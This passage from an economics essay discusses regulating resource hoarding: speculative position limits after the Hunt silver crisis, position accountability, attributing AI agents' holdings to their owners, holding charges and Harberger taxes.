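The silver crisis led American regulators to require exchanges to limit speculators' positions. They reasoned that a market can absorb only so much buying or selling by one trader at once. Berkovitz recounts that an official advisory committee had earlier found such limits of little use and preferred better monitoring, while the regulators' own economists had recommended limits for markets that large traders could influence.

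In January 1980, COMEX set its overall limit at 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces. This would have made a position like the Hunts' much harder to build through futures. But the Hunts could still have bought bullion, and a limit on futures alone could encourage a determined buyer to do so. Limits can also keep out large traders who would have offered both to buy and to sell.

The timing of a limit matters as much as its size. A limit set before anyone has a large position prevents the problem, but one imposed suddenly later may force large owners to sell all at once into a market with few buyers. A regulator that wanted to limit existing holdings would do better to announce a gradual reduction.

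From 1992, the regulator allowed exchanges to replace some position limits on metals with position accountability, a softer rule. A trader whose position passes a certain level must explain it if asked, and the exchange can order them not to increase it. Strict limits still apply in the delivery month, when a shortage does the most damage. This approach suits large owners with legitimate reasons to hold, but it works only if the exchange asks questions early.

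To enforce limits on AI agents' holdings, regulators would also need to identify who owns each agent. The Hunts traded through about 20 firms, and the brokers did not know the full extent of their positions elsewhere. One company could much more easily divide its holdings among a thousand agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss similar fraud with fake identities, and suggest digital credentials that link an account to a unique person. Regulators would have to add up everything controlled by the same owner, and perhaps by agents with the same goal.

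### Charges for holding

A government could charge owners for keeping a resource instead of limiting how much they hold. An annual charge of 2% of the resource's value would make waiting less attractive to everyone, whether or not they could lend. With a 5% interest rate, the price would have to rise by about 7% a year to make holding worthwhile.

The charge would bring more of the resource to market now. In the earlier two-date example, it would have the same effect as a 2% yearly risk of seizure, raising sales at the first date from about 81 units to 89. If the owners were keeping the ore because it will be more useful in 30 years, the charge would cause waste.

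A more selective charge would exempt owners who keep a standing offer to sell close to the market price. They could still hold a large stock, but buyers would know where to get some of it. Standing offers are risky for owners because other traders may act on news first. If a mine collapses and the price jumps from 100 to 120, someone may buy at 102 before the owner can react. Owners would want compensation for this risk, and they might withdraw their offers in a crisis, when buyers most needed them.

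A stricter rule, often called a Harberger tax after the economist Arnold Harberger, makes each owner name a price, pay a yearly percentage of it and sell to anyone who offers that much. At 2%, an investor willing to sell a unit of metal for 110 would pay 2.20 a year. A factory that would lose 300 without the unit might name 300 and pay 6. The rule would put every holding up for sale at a price everyone can see. But the factory would pay more than the investor for the same unit, even though it may be putting the metal to better use. The rule therefore seems better suited to idle stockpiles and unused bandwidth than to materials needed for production.
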